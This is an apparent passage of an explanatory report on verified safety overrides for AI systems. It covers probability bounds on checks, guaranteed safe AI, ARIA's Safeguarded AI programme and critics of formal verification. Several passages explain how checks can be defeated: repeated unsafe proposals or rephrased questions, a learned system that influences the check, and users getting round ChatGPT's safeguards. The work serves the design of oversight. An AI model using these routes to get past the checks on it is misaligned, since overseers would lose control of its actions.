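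The usual fallback is to refuse. Refusing is safe when someone asks how to make a weapon, but it could be dangerous when a parent asks what to do for a child who has swallowed cleaning fluid. A fixed message with a poison centre's phone number would be a better fallback for that question.

Two conditions hold. Most users never need the override, as the low refusal rates in the previous section show, and the service can check an answer before the user sees it. However, a user can rephrase a refused question and try again.

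### Why repeated attempts defeat a check

Wan and colleagues show that repeated attempts make a check much more likely to admit an unsafe proposal. In their example, the check admits each unsafe proposal with probability 5%. The learned system submits ten unsafe proposals one after another and carries out the first that passes. If the errors are independent, the probability that the check admits at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals, it is about 92%.

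This can happen even if the learned system isn't deceptive, because developers often have a language model generate several candidates or try again after a rejection.

The size of the effect depends on how the check's errors are related. If the check errs on either all the proposals or none, the risk stays at 5%. If it never errs on more than one, the risk rises to 50% with 10 proposals and 100% with 20.

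Certifying a whole set of actions removes the problem. The override first calculates which actions it will permit, and engineers limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the highest risk that any learned system can cause in that decision, even one that knows the true state and searches the set for a mistake. A 5% limit therefore still holds after 50 attempts within the same decision.

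Barrier filters and shields already work this way when their model is correct and the state is fully known. The original Simplex design avoids the problem because its learned controller proposes only one action per step.

For a whole run, Wan and colleagues prove that

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range of states the override treats as possible. εₜ is the probability that the override permits an action at step t that is unsafe for at least one state in that range. η is the risk left over from the proofs engineers completed in advance, including the one for the fallback.

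If the override uses a deterministic calculation, engineers can make every εₜ zero. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, the risk for the run is then at most 1.1%. If the override relied on a statistical test with an error of 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, those errors alone would add up to 100%, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Engineers can easily underestimate Γ. If they estimate ranges for 13 independent quantities, and each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all 13 do is only 51%.

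No term in the formula depends on the learned system, so developers can retrain or replace that system without repeating the safety argument. A worse system only triggers the fallback more often. This holds only if the learned system cannot influence the check. If the override skips its calculation whenever the learned system reports high confidence, that system can bypass the check.

Engineers can calculate a set of safe motions for a robot. For a software agent, a rule such as "change nothing outside this folder" defines a set of allowed actions without listing every command. A classifier that screens text gives weaker protection, because it would accept so many texts that at least one is almost certainly harmful, and a persistent user can search for it. Developers can still reduce the risk by lowering the classifier's error rate and limiting the number of attempts. At an error rate of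 0.1%, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 4.9%.

### When two situations look alike

An override can certify a useful set only if it knows enough about the state. Suppose an agent finds two folders that look the same to every check it can run. One is disposable, and the other holds a company's only backups. For pairs of situations like this, Wan and colleagues prove that

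ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the probability that the override permits something unsafe in the dangerous situation, and β is the probability that it blocks the useful action in the harmless one. δ measures how well the available information distinguishes the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). When two situations look alike but need different decisions, the override cannot reliably prevent unsafe actions in one and still reliably permit the useful action in the other.

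If δ is 0, an override that permits the dangerous deletion at most 1% of the time must block the harmless one at least 99% of the time. If δ is 0.6, it must block the harmless one at least 39% of the time. To keep both error rates at or below 5%, δ has to be at least 0.9.

A better algorithm cannot avoid this limit, because it comes from the information available. More measurements help only if their results differ between the two situations. In one standard model of sensor noise, taking four times as many measurements at most doubles the upper limit on δ.

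Wan and colleagues describe several ways to operate safely without telling the situations apart. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for instance by keeping the backups where the agent can't access them. Or the override can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, much as Carr and colleagues' shields do for robots with limited sensors. In this case, the agent could copy the folder to other storage before deleting it. If no action is safe in both situations, the override has to use the fallback.

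The limit is especially severe for advice. A pharmacist and a poisoner can type the same question about a lethal dose, so δ is zero if the override's only input is the text. The service could verify that the user is a pharmacist, or give an answer that is harmless whichever of them is asking.

Developers can also deliberately accept some risk. The bound applies to the error rate in each situation, regardless of how often that situation occurs. If one in 100,000 people who ask the question is a poisoner, a chatbot that always answers helps a poisoner in one of every 100,000 such conversations. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the answer makes possible, which is outside the theorem's scope.

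### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Wan and colleagues take the set of safe actions as given, so someone still has to provide the model and the definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building both for much more general systems. Their design, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A *world model* predicts how the AI's outputs would affect the world and how uncertain those predictions are.
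- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

These parts correspond to the model, safe set and switching rule of a Simplex system. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a monitor that detects when the world model is wrong and a trustworthy backup that can then bring the system to a safe state. Operators could approve the AI for a limited period and verify it again before extending its use, so that each proof has to cover only a short period.

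The main argument for this design is that testing finds failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A second argument is that the design could cost less, because developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new AI system but could reuse a specification and a verification method.

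The proposed uses range widely in difficulty, from translating code to stabilizing the climate. For code translation, the specification can require that the new program behave like the old one, and the world model only has to describe the program's inputs and possible attackers. A climate plan would need a model of how the climate and ecosystems would respond to each possible intervention.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to test the idea in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original 2024 plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in settings such as energy grids, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

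ARIA has since cancelled a project to develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the project to software tools for modelling and proof. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

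As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects will run to completion. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA changed direction because AI advanced faster than it expected, so the change is not evidence that a gatekeeper cannot work. But the most ambitious test of one will not take place as planned. Proofs are also easier in cybersecurity than in most settings, because a program's state is exact and engineers can define many security requirements precisely.

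### What the critics dispute

Critics accept that engineers can prove things about a model but doubt that the model will match the world. Dickson gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the physical landing, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

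Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The guarantee then accounts for errors in the model but is too weak for long tasks, and someone still has to establish ε.

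They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. People might still be unable to inspect such a model, though. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that we should not expect a general agent's predictive model to be equally good across its whole environment, so a verifier would need to know where the model is reliable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic and cites research in which agents learned world models with measurable errors.

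Average accuracy would not be enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in observation, memory or prediction can spread into unsafe decisions. A language model can also write a world model as a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes mechanical checks for such programs, such as whether their probabilities add up to one, but a program can pass these checks and still describe the world wrongly.

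In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they analysed specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model lets regulators and the public examine them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

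Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. An override largely avoids this objection because it checks each output instead of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for the same approach, which does not require the network to be interpretable.

The dispute about specifications is clearest for DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In a reply published with the essay, a reader says the proposal concerned narrower checks, such as proving that a synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens.

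Both sides can cite the original paper, which contains both the narrow check and a broader one. The narrow check compares a sequence with a list of known pathogens, which a machine can do without simulating a body, but it could miss a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. The broader check would limit the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, but it would need the biological knowledge that Dickson says is missing.

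Narrow rules can also fail when a capable AI works against them. A substitute measure of harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once the AI searches for plans that satisfy the measure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using AI to criticize proposed specifications and find cases where two specifications disagree. They also recommend defining safety for the whole system where possible. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit anything, even though they cannot write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like.

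### What cheaper proof would save

Proof used to require so much specialist labour that engineers applied it only to small systems. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article from ARIA, reports that general-purpose AI has now done some of this work on widely used software. In 2026, the team behind Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, used such AI to rewrite the compression library zlib and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

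A small, separate program checks every step of a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They still have to make sure the AI proved the right statement. For example, a proof that a compression library always returns the original data does not show that the library makes files smaller, because a program that copied each file without compressing it would also return the original data.

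The time AI saves by speeding up proofs depends on how much of the work is proof. Suppose engineers spend 100 days on a robot's override, with 60 on proofs, 25 on the model and 15 on the safety requirement. If AI cuts the time for proofs by 95%, the total falls to 43 days. If an override for a chatbot would take 10 days of proof and 90 days of defining harm, the same cut would reduce the total only to 90.5 days.

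Earlier results suggest that proof is often not the main obstacle. Feng and colleagues' proofs for adaptive shields took little human time, but someone still had to write a correct model of the train. The delivery robot broke its safety limit despite a valid proof because the proof relied on an incorrect model. Making the proof easier to produce would not have corrected that model.

If proofs took less work, overrides could still reduce performance less. Engineers could verify a more capable fallback with the same effort, which would probably let the override intervene later and slow the machine less each time. They could also update the proof whenever they changed the machine. Robots and some software agents would benefit most, because engineers can already describe much of what counts as safe for them.

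For other systems, the work shifts from proving to checking what the proof assumes. Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more proofs, and ARIA is funding tools that help people examine them. Jeff Williams, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, calls specification the biggest gap even for ordinary software, because security requirements are often incomplete and depend on what a business needs. AI can propose a specification as well as a proof, but a proof checker cannot verify that the specification matches what people wanted.
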